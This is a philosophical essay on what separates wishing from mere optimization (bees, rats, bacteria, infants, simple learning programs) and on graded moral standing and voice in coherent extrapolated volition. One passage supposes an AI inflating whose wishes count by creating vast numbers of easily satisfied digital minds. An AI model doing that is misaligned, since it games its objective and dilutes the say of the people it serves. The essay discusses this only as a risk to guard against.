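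When a honeybee keeps finding nectar in yellow flowers, that experience causes its inner signal for yellow to control where it lands. The bee now has its own reason for landing on yellow flowers, or at least something close to one. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, similarly argues that an agent must control what it does and that it acquires this control by learning.

This requirement excludes thermostats and bacteria without needing a specific exception for them. *E. coli* keeps a chemical record of the last few seconds, but the record doesn't change how its receptors control its motors. A slime mold's habituation lasts longer, but it only weakens an existing response and doesn't give an inner state a new function.

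Plants are harder to classify. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* quotes the philosopher Michael Tye's claim that plants do not learn from experience, and criticizes him for citing no evidence. Segundo Ortin and Calvo think that research on plant learning, memory and anticipation justifies calling plants cognitive agents in a literal sense. Markel couldn't reproduce the best-known evidence of associative learning in peas, so it is too early to include plants on this basis, but Tye is wrong to treat the matter as obvious.

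Learning is also easy to build. A spam filter that learns from the messages its owner deletes has inner states that control its sorting because of its own past. If someone copies the trained filter onto a second computer, the copy works identically but has never learned anything. The original therefore seems to meet Dretske's requirement while the copy does not, though nobody would treat the two programs differently.

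A more basic problem is that the bee wanted nectar before it learned how to get it. Otherwise, learning how would have been no use to it. Dretske allows for this, because in his theory a creature's desires determine which outcomes make it learn. A newborn searching for a nipple likewise seems to want milk before it has learned where milk comes from.

### Rewards

Timothy Schroeder, developing Dretske's idea, argues that desires drive learning from rewards. In his technical sense, a reward is anything that triggers this learning. Pober repeats an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly about Juan, a beginning dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. If she smiles and this makes him more likely to take the same step next time, her smile was a reward, and Juan wants her to smile or wants something the smile signifies, such as her approval.

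Learning of this kind depends on the difference between the reward a creature expects and the reward it gets. In a simple version, the new expectation is

*V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *V* is the old expectation, *r* is the reward received and *α* determines how fast the creature learns. Suppose Juan expects a reward of 2 for stepping back and gets 10. If *α* is ¼, his expectation rises to 4. If he gets 10 again, it rises to 5.5. It stops changing when the reward no longer surprises him.

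*Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes why he connects this learning with desire. In ordinary speech, rewarding someone means giving them something they want. So if the science of learning reveals what rewards are, it also reveals what wanting is. The argument works only if the ordinary and technical senses of "reward" refer to the same thing, which a critic could deny. For example, a spam filter learns when it is corrected, but it is odd to say that the filter got what it wanted.

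Arpaly and Schroeder's theory explains why Quinn's Radioman doesn't want to turn on radios. He is disposed to turn them on, but doing so need not reward him. Pober mentions a possible difficulty. If we added the right learning signal and changed nothing else about him, Arpaly and Schroeder would apparently have to say that he now wants the radios on, although the signal might only have strengthened a tic.

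Schroeder's theory also allows for idle wishes, since it doesn't require a creature to act on its desires. According to the encyclopedia, the theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could want sunny days, as long as representations of sunny days drove its learning. Many people find this hard to accept. Carolyn Morillo offers a way to avoid part of this implication by identifying pleasure with activity in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. If she is right, anything with such a system can feel.

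Some evidence counts against Morillo. Rats that have lost their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system. This suggests that pleasure doesn't need the reward system. But these experiments don't show that rewards can drive learning in something that feels no pleasure, which is what a defender of unfeeling agents needs.

Bees, rats and babies all learn from rewards, while thermostats don't and there is no good evidence that bacteria do. But a few lines of code can also learn from rewards. Pober defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them, and treats the dopamine circuit as the way mammals carry out that calculation. Requiring dopamine would exclude even the most sophisticated machine imaginable, and it is hard to see why dopamine would matter morally.

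Pober's version of the theory fits extrapolation better than Arpaly and Schroeder's original. They hold that desires depend on what a creature finds rewarding when it gets it, while Pober holds that they depend on what it expects to find rewarding, and expectations can be wrong. In his example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Her refusing them would be rather like Fred asking for box A. Extrapolation that accounted for how frog legs would taste to her could correct her expectation, as her first bite did.

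### When the food goes bad

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because past rewards have made it a habit to press whenever it sees a lever. The devaluation test distinguishes these explanations by making the food unappealing and seeing whether the rat stops pressing.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the second food. In the final test, pressing the lever produced no food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

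The second group matters because illness might make any rat sluggish. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) created the aversion by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill (*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Rats in both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. Leaving out the food also matters, because if pressing had delivered disgusting pellets, the rats might have learned from that experience not to press. Instead they had to combine two things they already knew, that the lever had produced this food and that this food was now bad.

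In later experiments, however, Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again, as if they had to discover that they no longer liked it. But Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

To try to reconcile these findings, Balleine and colleagues used rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After the illness, the rats performed the second action less whether or not they had tasted the sugar water again, but they performed the first action less only if they had. So even in a rat, wanting food may involve more than one process.

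Brain damage can also separate learning to work for food from keeping track of what the food is worth. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged a taste-related region of rats' cortex. The rats still learned to press levers and pull chains, but devaluing the food had less effect on them.

Devaluation can serve as a line because it separates what a creature takes to be true from what it values. A rat can still expect food from the lever after it stops wanting the food. In *E. coli*, a single signal serves both functions, so there is no separate value to change.

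However, the test works better for classifying actions than creatures. A rat that has pressed a lever for long enough may keep pressing after the food goes bad, much as someone might drive to their old office on the first day of a new job, even though both still want things.

No well-known devaluation experiment has used an organism without neurons. Adler's mutants swam toward a sugar they couldn't use, but that didn't test devaluation, because they hadn't learned to seek the sugar while it was useful and then found that it wasn't. To test a slime mold, researchers would have to teach it to do something for a particular outcome, make that outcome bad, and see whether the mold stopped before it met the outcome again.

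Everyday observations of babies and bees don't settle the matter either. A full baby turns away from a bottle, and a bee leaves an empty flower, but both are reacting to something in front of them. The test is whether they would stop a learned action while the bottle or flower was out of reach.

Suppose one program stores a single number for each action and rates pressing a lever for food pellets at 0.9. If the pellets become harmful, it will keep pressing until it gets a pellet and lowers the rating. A second program stores two facts, that pressing the lever produces pellets and that pellets are worth 0.9. If a reading from elsewhere lowers the pellets' value to −1, it stops pressing at once. Only the second program would count as goal-directed, and it needs just a few more lines of code than the first.

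### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person is someone who has desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that desire not to lead them to smoke. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a being that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on, and he thought that all nonhuman animals and all very young children are wantons.

Extrapolation draws on this capacity, because Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would wish if they were more the people they wished they were. The procedure can use the smoker's wish to be someone who didn't want cigarettes, but a rat or a baby has no such wish for it to use.

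But Frankfurt granted that wantons have desires, so his distinction between persons and wantons doesn't separate wishes from mere optimization. A toddler can wish for her mother to come back without having any view about that wish.

Desires about desires may also be less special than they sound. The encyclopedia describes a man who wants to yell at a drunk outside his window, but wants not to act on that desire because he doesn't want rocks thrown at the window. His second desire is ordinary planning that happens to concern his own mind.

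Wilcox uses an argument from the philosopher Mark Rowlands to dispute the idea that reflection gives people a kind of control over their desires that animals lack. If an animal lacks control because its strongest desire determines what it does, then a person may lack control too, because her strongest desire about her desires might determine which of them she endorses. Adding another layer of reflection would raise the same problem.

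Even a simple device can have the outward form of such reflection. Suppose a thermostat lowers its own set point whenever the month's electricity bill passes $200. It has a rule about its own target, but that doesn't make it a person, presumably because the set point wasn't a desire. So Frankfurt's requirement depends on some other way of telling which states are desires.

### Aims that knowledge could change

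Extrapolating someone's wishes means working out what they would want if they knew more. This suggests a way to distinguish wishes from optimization. We could say that a being has a wish only if knowing more could change what it aims at. This is a proposal for drawing that distinction, not a standard theory of desire, and which beings it admits depends heavily on the details.

Changing the means in response to correct information can't be enough to separate wishes from optimization. A thermostat that reads too high because it sits above a radiator also changes what it does when it gets the true reading, much as Fred does when he switches boxes.

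But it would be too strict to require that knowledge be able to change what a being ultimately cares about. A mother may want her child to live no matter what she learns. Many followers of Hume think all our deepest desires are like this, and that information only changes what we want for the sake of something else. If Fred wants the diamond in order to impress his neighbor, he will stop wanting it when he hears that she despises diamonds, but he may go on wanting to impress her.

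A moderate version therefore requires a being to represent at least some outcomes as worth getting, and to be able to drop such an outcome on learning that it isn't worth getting. Fred passes because he can stop wanting the diamond. The thermostat fails because it has no such outcome to drop and only turns a switch on and off to reach a fixed temperature. The hobbyist's thermostat, which swaps its signals when the heater turns out to cool the room, fails for the same reason.

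Experience can change what attracts a bacterium. For example, *E. coli* makes more galactose receptors after exposure to galactose. But this doesn't correct a mistake, because galactose can attract a cell without benefiting it, as Adler's mutants show. The cell also doesn't correct its aim when a food stops attracting it through the receptor Aer, because it is still seeking the same conditions.

Geneticists could stop the mutants from chasing galactose by removing the receptor, and a cell might survive the change. But this would not inform the cell of anything, just as a surgeon would not inform Fred by cutting out his interest in diamonds. Natural selection could also correct the error, but only by replacing the mutants with cells that ignore galactose. Asking what one of these mutants would aim at if it knew more therefore amounts to asking what some other organism would aim at. Fulda thinks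 bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have. A cell could fit that description even if there is no fact about what it would aim at if it knew more.

Babies barely pass the moderate version. A six-month-old who grabs a bar of soap may stop wanting it after biting it. Whether a newborn passes depends on what we mean by saying that knowledge *could* change its aims. If we allow for years of growth, every healthy newborn passes, but so does a fertilized egg. If we count only what a newborn can learn now, it may have a few wishes about milk and warmth. This would explain why Yudkowsky worried about extrapolating an infant from only the contents of its head.

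Insects are harder to classify. A honeybee that has been visiting yellow flowers will switch to blue ones when the yellow ones run out of nectar. It meets the criterion if it represents reaching a yellow flower as an outcome worth getting, but not if yellow merely triggers landing. The bumblebees that used memory to weigh heat against sweeter food look more like the first case, but that experiment wasn't designed to settle this question.

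The program that stored the pellets' value separately also passes. It aims at pellets, and it stops when it learns that they are harmful. We could exclude it by requiring that learning be able to change an agent's ultimate aims, because nothing the program learns can change how it scores harm. But learning may also be unable to change a rat's aversion to being sick, or the mother's wish for her child to live.

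### The lines compared

The table applies each requirement to the same cases. It uses the moderate version of the requirement that knowledge could change a being's aims. "Program" means the two-fact lever-pressing program with simple sensors and the ability to learn from rewards.

| Case | Perceives | Learns new roles for inner states | Learns from rewards | Passes devaluation test | Reflects on desires | Knowledge could change aims |
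|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *E. coli* | No | No | No | Untested | No | No |
| Slime mold | Probably not | Doubtful | No good evidence | Untested | No | Doubtful |
| Pea plant | Probably not | Disputed | No good evidence | Untested | No | Doubtful |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Perhaps |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
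| Six-month-old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No capacity in the table admits the rat and the baby while excluding every simple machine. Perception comes closest, but the face-tracking camera might qualify even though it doesn't learn or want anything. Requiring reflection on desires excludes the program, but also the baby and almost every animal.

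### Small learners and infants

It seems hard to set the requirements for having a wish high enough to exclude a program that someone could write in an afternoon without also excluding infants and many animals.

Excluding infants is less damaging to the agency criterion than it seems. A baby who fails a demanding test of agency can still have moral standing because it can feel. The problem is more serious for views like Wilcox's, which make agency necessary for standing. But Wilcox requires only action for a reason, so he need not adopt Frankfurt's standard.

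Excluding infants matters for voice, however. If wishes require reflection on one's own desires, a baby contributes nothing to Yudkowsky's procedure, and adults have to protect it through what they wish for it. Yudkowsky was content with something like this for infants. Moret distrusts such proxies and would think this puts babies in the same insecure position as animals now.

It is harder to accept that the program has moral standing. If it isn't connected to anything, one could deny that it represents pellets, since its programmer could rename "pellet" as "penalty" throughout and it would run as before. Burge would require something in the code to pick out pellets in the world, and nothing does. But this objection no longer works if the hobbyist connects the program to a lever, a pellet dispenser and a camera that can recognize a pellet in any light. The robot would then meet every requirement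 in the table except reflection, and switching it off still wouldn't seem to wrong it.

Combining the requirements therefore makes a machine that passes harder to build, but doesn't exclude machines like this one. The encyclopedia describes theories on which a creature has a desire if it has enough of the typical features, such as acting on its beliefs, taking pleasure in getting what it wants and seeing what it wants as good. A rat has more of these features than the robot. But pleasure separates them most clearly, and an agency criterion that excluded the robot for lacking pleasure would also exclude the unfeeling planner.

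A defender who wants to keep the planner could instead point out that she can question almost any of her projects, give one up because of something she read, and form a new one that nobody designed her to have. The robot can change its mind about very little besides pellets. This difference clearly matters for voice, because extrapolation has more to work out when more of a being's aims could change with knowledge. It is less clear why the difference should settle moral standing. If frustrating a correctable aim is bad for the planner, the defender still has to explain why it isn't even slightly bad for the robot.

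## Whether the line must be sharp

A defender could reply that the planner clearly has moral standing, the robot clearly lacks it, and no exact point divides the beings in between. People often make useful distinctions without exact boundaries, and a line can be vague without being arbitrary, so this reply need not be evasive.

### Vague lines and arbitrary lines

A line is vague if some cases don't clearly fall on either side. The line between day and night is vague because dusk is not clearly either, even though noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. A line is arbitrary if there is no good reason to draw it there. The rule that only agents with more than one cell have moral standing is sharp but arbitrary, because a second cell makes no moral difference.

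The reason for drawing a line sometimes settles only roughly where it should go. Many countries set the voting age at 18 because voting takes some maturity. Maturity develops gradually, so 17 or 19 might have worked as well. Age is still a sensible criterion, unlike handedness, because it is related to maturity.

A critic might start with the planner, who can question almost any of her projects, and imagine removing a tiny part of that ability, so that she can no longer reconsider her taste in hats. She surely still has standing. After 10,000 such removals, she can change her mind only about pellets. If no single removal could end her standing, then a being as limited as the robot has standing too.

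The argument must be faulty, because it works just as well in reverse. If the robot has no standing, and no tiny addition could give it any, then the planner has none either. The same reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since adding one hair never stops a bald man being bald. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, but they disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some think baldness begins at an exact number of hairs that nobody could discover, and others think there is no such number.

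So the agency criterion can survive without a sharp boundary. Brouwer and van der Deijl doubted that anyone could draw a principled line between HAL and a thermostat. Their doubt is a reasonable objection if complexity is the wrong basis for that line, but not merely because complexity comes in degrees.

Vagueness explains how the planner and the robot could differ in moral standing without an exact point where the difference begins, but it doesn't show that they do differ. Someone who thinks it is slightly wrong to frustrate the robot will say that the robot is on the same side of the line as the planner, so the defender still has to name something important that the robot clearly lacks.

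### Discovered and decided boundaries

Godfrey-Smith thinks we discover the limits of sentience but decide on the boundaries of moral consideration. For example, we might discover that a snail feels something when it is shocked, but on his view people would still have to work out whether its feelings should restrain us, and they could do so more or less reasonably.

He still thinks some decisions are better than others. Ethical judgments organize social life, so people who disagree often can't simply accept the disagreement. Once they ask each other for reasons, they come under pressure to treat similar cases alike. New facts add to the pressure. Someone who protects crabs because crabs trade off pain against food needs to explain why they ignore bumblebees, now that researchers have found a similar trade-off in bumblebees.

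But this pressure depends on which similarities people think are important. A defender of agency sees that the planner makes plans as we do, while a sentientist sees that she feels nothing. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his view leaves a good deal of freedom here, so two communities might draw the boundary on different sides of the planner without either being wrong. That is hard to accept if moral standing means counting for one's own sake, because nothing about the planner changes when she moves from one community to the other.

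He also distinguishes two ways sentience might be gradual. Under partial gradualism, a creature either has some minimal feeling or has none, and feeling comes in degrees only above that minimum. Under complete gradualism, there may be no yes-or-no answer even to whether a creature has minimal feeling. Complete gradualism looks awkward for sentientism, which seems to need a definite list of sentient beings.

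The philosopher Selim Berker suggested a way to avoid this in the discussion after Godfrey-Smith's lecture. Godfrey-Smith had described sentientism as the view that all and only sentient beings have interests "worthy of moral consideration". Berker pointed out that worthiness comes in degrees. If sentience does too, the two can increase together, so that nothing jumps from not mattering at all to mattering a great deal. Godfrey-Smith welcomed the idea, saying that beings that are more clearly sentient have interests more worthy of consideration.

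Berker's suggestion is plausible if "more clearly" refers to how fully a being is sentient, but not if it refers to how sure we are that it is sentient. A paralyzed patient may feel as much as anyone even when her doctors can't confirm it, and poor evidence doesn't make her interests less worthy.

Godfrey-Smith expects biologists to eventually replace "sentience" with several more precise concepts, as they did with "life", and thinks that different features might then call for different kinds of consideration. Defenders of the agency criterion could treat "agency" the same way. They might say that having a target counts for almost nothing, being able to learn that a target isn't worth reaching counts for more, and being able to rethink one's whole life counts for a great deal. Bacteria would then meet the criterion, but with only minimal moral standing.

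### Counting for a little

A being can count for less than a person because it has less at stake or because the same stake is given less weight. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo illustrates this with a choice between saving an elephant and a mouse. Peter Singer would give equal weight to equal suffering, so he would save the elephant only if it stood to suffer more. Kagan would save it for that reason and also because he thinks an elephant's suffering matters more than the same amount of suffering in a mouse. Sebo describes Kagan's approach as a kind of double counting.

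Suppose the elephant would suffer 10 units and the mouse 2. On Singer's view, the suffering of five mice would matter as much as the elephant's. If Kagan gave the mouse's suffering half the weight of the elephant's, it would take ten mice.

To hold that a bacterium's failure matters less than a person's, a defender of the agency criterion needs something like Kagan's discount, on which the bacterium's aims matter less. The defender can't appeal to how little the failure hurts, since it may not hurt at all, or to how small the failure is, since a bacterium that finds no food fails at nearly everything it does.

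How much less depends on how many bacteria there are. BioNumbers' *Number of cells of bacteria and archaea estimated to inhabit Earth* gives a figure of about 10³⁰ cells. (Archaea are single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria.) With 8 billion people, that makes

10³⁰ / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10²⁰

bacteria per person. If bacteria together are not to outweigh humanity, each must count for less than

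1 / (1.25 × 10²⁰) = 8 × 10⁻²¹

of a person, or eight thousandths of a billionth of a billionth.

The population estimate is rough. BioNumbers' *Total number of cells* gives 5 × 10³⁰, which would lower the limit to 1.6 × 10⁻²¹. According to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, a 2018 inventory of life on Earth put the uncertainty in total bacterial mass at a factor of about nine, compared with 1.2 for plants. If the count of 10³⁰ is uncertain by the same factor, the limit could be from about 9 × 10⁻²² to 7 × 10⁻²⁰, and it would still be minute after any plausible correction.

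Even this limit gives bacteria more moral weight than most people would accept. If all bacteria together mattered as much as all humans, the deaths of 1 percent of them would be as bad as the deaths of 80 million people.

### Whether the weight is principled

One way to choose a weight is to start with cases we feel sure about. Suppose a course of antibiotics kills 10 trillion bacteria and saves a patient's life. The treatment is justified as long as each bacterium counts for less than 10⁻¹³ of a person, so someone thinking only about medicine might settle on 10⁻¹⁴. But at that weight, all the bacteria on Earth would count for more than a million times as much as humanity. If she then lowers the weight because of the global count, she is adjusting it to get the answer she wants, since she has learned nothing new about what a bacterium is like.

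It would be better to derive the weight from something about bacteria. The table uses two natural scales, mass and information. For mass, the assumed figures are a trillionth of a gram for a bacterium and 60 kilograms for a person. For information, the figures are the hundredth of a bit per second that Mattingly and colleagues measured in *E. coli* and a generous assumption of a billion bits per second for a person's senses.

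| How a bacterium counts | Weight relative to a person | All bacteria relative to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Equally with a person | 1 | 1.25 × 10²⁰ |
| By information received | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.25 billion |
| By body mass | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | About 2,000 |
| At the break-even weight | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |

Neither scale gives a small enough weight, and body mass would also make a whale count for more than a thousand people. Counting neurons gives bacteria no weight, but worms are then a problem. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) cites an informal estimate that there are between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, many of them in nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. At 86 billion neurons per person, humans have less than 1 percent of the total.

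A steeper scale could produce any weight we like. For example, squaring the ratio of body masses gives about 3 × 10⁻³⁴, which is more than small enough. But the only apparent reason to square the ratio is to get the answer we want.

Sebo thinks we should be suspicious of the wish for a comfortable answer. He adapts an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared one million people with a million units of pleasure each to two million people with 999,999 units each. The larger population seems better. If we keep doubling the population and subtracting one unit per person, we end up preferring a vast population whose members have one unit each. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Sebo replaces the last population with ants and calls the result the rebugnant conclusion. Under classical utilitarianism, we should maximize total pleasure, so other things being equal, we should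 create the ants rather than a smaller human population if the ants would have more pleasure in total.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory. He argues that we would expect some true conclusions to seem implausible to us, given our self-interest, our bias toward our own species and our trouble grasping large numbers. This weakens the case for setting a bacterium's moral weight to match our reactions. But our trouble grasping large numbers is also a reason to distrust the thought that each doubling makes the world better.

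In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accept that humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" if certain ethical principles are correct. But they note that people might find this conclusion absurd enough to justify rejecting whatever principles seem to require it. Rejecting the principles is more honest than keeping them and inventing a tiny number to avoid the result.

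Small claims may not always add up to outweigh a large one. Many people believe, without having thought about microbes, that no number of mild headaches could justify letting someone die. If they are right, bacteria could each have a little standing without together outweighing a person, and nobody would need to defend a figure like 8 × 10⁻²¹. Sebo allows that rejecting the utilitarian way of adding up pleasure could block his conclusion, though he prefers to accept the conclusion. However, headaches shade into migraines, and migraines into worse things, so it is hard to say how bad a harm must be before enough cases of it would outweigh a death, but that boundary may just be vague.

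Sebo also suggests practical reasons for not giving priority to tiny creatures. We know little about how to improve their lives, and human survival may do more for other beings in the long run. The first reason is weaker if aims matter even without feeling. We don't know what would please a bacterium, but we know that *E. coli* swims toward serine, which we could manufacture in large quantities.

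Graded standing has another drawback, which humans may notice only when they imagine themselves lower on the scale. Sebo points out that a population of beings like us would look to much larger beings much as an insect population looks to us. If a vast mind's capacities exceeded ours as far as ours exceed a bacterium's, the same scale would let it give our deaths as little weight as we give those of the bacteria we kill by washing our hands. Someone who finds that outrageous has a reason to think that standing stops increasing at some point, or that it doesn't depend on capacities in this way.

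### Doubtful standing and slight standing

Suppose one creature certainly counts for a thousandth of a person, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting as much as a person. If we multiply weight by probability, both come to 0.001. But research could show that the second creature counts fully or not at all, while the first creature's weight would stay the same.

Partial moral standing and a small chance of sentience also differ in large groups. If moral claims add up, a thousand creatures that each count a thousandth as much as a person together count as much as one person. But a thousand dust mites that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient probably don't include one that feels, because they are built alike, so most likely all of them feel or none do. Someone who helps them all has a small chance of benefiting a thousand sentient creatures and will most likely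 benefit none.

A bacterium's moral standing is uncertain in two ways. Sebo distinguishes empirical uncertainty, such as whether plants feel anything, from moral uncertainty, such as whether moral standing requires feeling. He believes that only sentient beings have moral standing, but he would still give some consideration to non-sentient living things because he might be wrong. He compares this to someone who is 90 percent confident in a moral theory that permits a killing and 10 percent confident in one that forbids it. It would seem wrong for her to act as if the second theory had no chance of being true.

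Moral uncertainty narrows the practical gap between sentientists and defenders of agency. A sentientist who thinks there is a small chance that aims matter by themselves may treat bacteria in much the same way as a defender of agency who is sure that bacteria matter slightly. But the sentientist still thinks bacteria probably have no standing, rather than a little.

Even if we discount each being's welfare by the probability that it is sentient, a very large population can still carry great moral weight. Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that bacteria are sentient and that, if they are, each has a billionth of a person's capacity for welfare. The product is 10⁻²¹, so 10³⁰ bacteria would count for as much as a billion people. Sebo calls this kind of result "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a mugger promises such an enormous payment tomorrow that even a tiny chance of it seems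 worth ten dollars today. He thinks it would be rash to put the chance that microbes are sentient at exactly zero.

One way out is to ignore probabilities that are small enough. This brings back a vague boundary, now between negligible and non-negligible probabilities, but there is a reason for having it that does not depend on bacteria. Someone who estimates a probability at one in a trillion could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, and it would be reckless to let that guess decide what happens to everyone else. Sebo thinks it is worse to treat a subject as an object than the reverse, but he also warns that treating objects as subjects can lead us to put them ahead of beings who do matter.

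### Moret's weighting

Moret's entry test, a non-negligible chance of being sentient, decides whose wishes the procedure extrapolates but not how much influence each being should have. In an online discussion of his paper, Moret shared a passage, left out of the published version, that supplies a rule adapted from Sebo:

share = probability of sentience × strength of the interests if the being is sentient.

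The strength of an interest is how good it would be to satisfy it or how bad it would be to frustrate it. Suppose a dust mite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient and, if it is sentient, its interest in something has a strength of 2, compared with 10 for a person's. Multiplied by the probability of sentience, the mite's interest counts for 0.002 and the person's for about 10, so 5,000 mites, far fewer than an old mattress can hold, would balance one person.

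Under this rule, a mite's interests count for less because we doubt that it feels and because they may be weaker, not because it is a mite. Moret wants equal interests to receive equal consideration, as Singer does. He adds that people setting the probability should allow for our long record of wrongly denying that other beings matter.

The rule is a good way to hedge when we must decide how careful to be with mites, but it is a stranger way to distribute votes. If an official is only half sure that a woman is a citizen, giving her half a vote guarantees the wrong result, since she is entitled to a whole vote or none. Half a vote might still be the best compromise if the official can't find out in time.

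Moret thinks mites or ants might take over if the procedure acted on their present desires. But he says it would act on what they would want after extrapolation, and would favor outcomes that respect as many wishes as possible. It would sacrifice humanity only if no more harmonious outcome were physically possible, which he considers unlikely but worth worrying about. The discussion made him less confident that anyone should implement the wider base, all things considered.

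The paper does guard against one way of inflating the number of beings whose wishes count. If the AI aimed to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create enormous numbers of digital minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy. Moret would have it act only on the wishes of beings who exist when it acts, so that they decide which new beings to create. This sensible safeguard would also stop a laboratory from gaining influence through beings it only planned to grow. But it offers little protection to a group that is already outnumbered. People are already outnumbered by bacteria, so his proposal depends on the entry test to protect them.

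### A stricter test for voice

Having a say in decisions could require more than receiving moral consideration. The law already protects children who are too young to vote. Sebo notes that a being might need language and reason to have a right to give informed consent, but not to have a right against unnecessary suffering. He also describes a pluralist view on which being alive, being sentient and being rational each support different rights.

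Bacteria would fail a stricter test, because having a voice requires having wishes, and no proposed line between wishing and optimizing clearly puts bacteria on the wishing side. Anyone who tried to extrapolate a bacterium's wishes would have to make them up.

Mistakes about who gets a voice in deciding the future are also worse than mistakes about who gets consideration. If we wrongly give bacteria a little consideration, we may waste some effort, but we can stop when we learn better. Giving 10³⁰ of them a voice would dilute everyone else's wishes, and it might be too late to correct this.

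Here a fairly sharp line may be necessary even if none exists in nature. Somebody has to tell the AI whose wishes to use, just as somebody has to tell election officials who can vote. Weighted shares could soften the line but not remove it, since the weights have to fall to zero somewhere. As with the voting age, we can tolerate a somewhat arbitrary cutoff if the test concerns something relevant and beings just outside it still have other protection.

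Simple organisms would be protected by the wishes of those in the extrapolation base, as Yudkowsky proposed for animals. If people knew more about bacteria, they might want to preserve rare strains, or conclude that defenders of the agency criterion were right. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition would then act on those wishes.

The obvious objection is that bacteria would then be safe only if others happened to care about them. Moret makes the same objection about animals, and his argument is hard to answer. Either membership in the base makes no difference to how well an animal fares, in which case there is no reason to dispute it, or those left out can expect to fare worse. He adds that people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them. He also argues that if people had chosen the members many years ago, they would have left out many powerless humans and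 seen nothing unfair about it.

The objection is much stronger for a pig than for a bacterium. A pig in a crate wants to get out, and a procedure that left this out would replace the pig's wish with ours. A bacterium has no wish to replace, and even a guardian voting on its behalf would have to rely on their own judgment. Designers who distrust future goodwill could instead build in a fixed rule against gratuitous destruction of living things. That would give bacteria some security without pretending they had voted for it, though it would also lock in the designers' views.

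However, a voice is not simply a higher level of consideration. The shocked snail may have a claim to consideration but not to a voice. If consideration required sentience and voice required wishes, the unfeeling planner would help decide the future even though she would not count for her own sake.

That combination is odd but not contradictory. People might give her a voice because they need her cooperation, much as they negotiate with a company without believing it matters for its own sake. But if someone would give her a voice even if she were powerless, because ignoring what she wants would be unfair *to her*, they already accept that she has moral standing.
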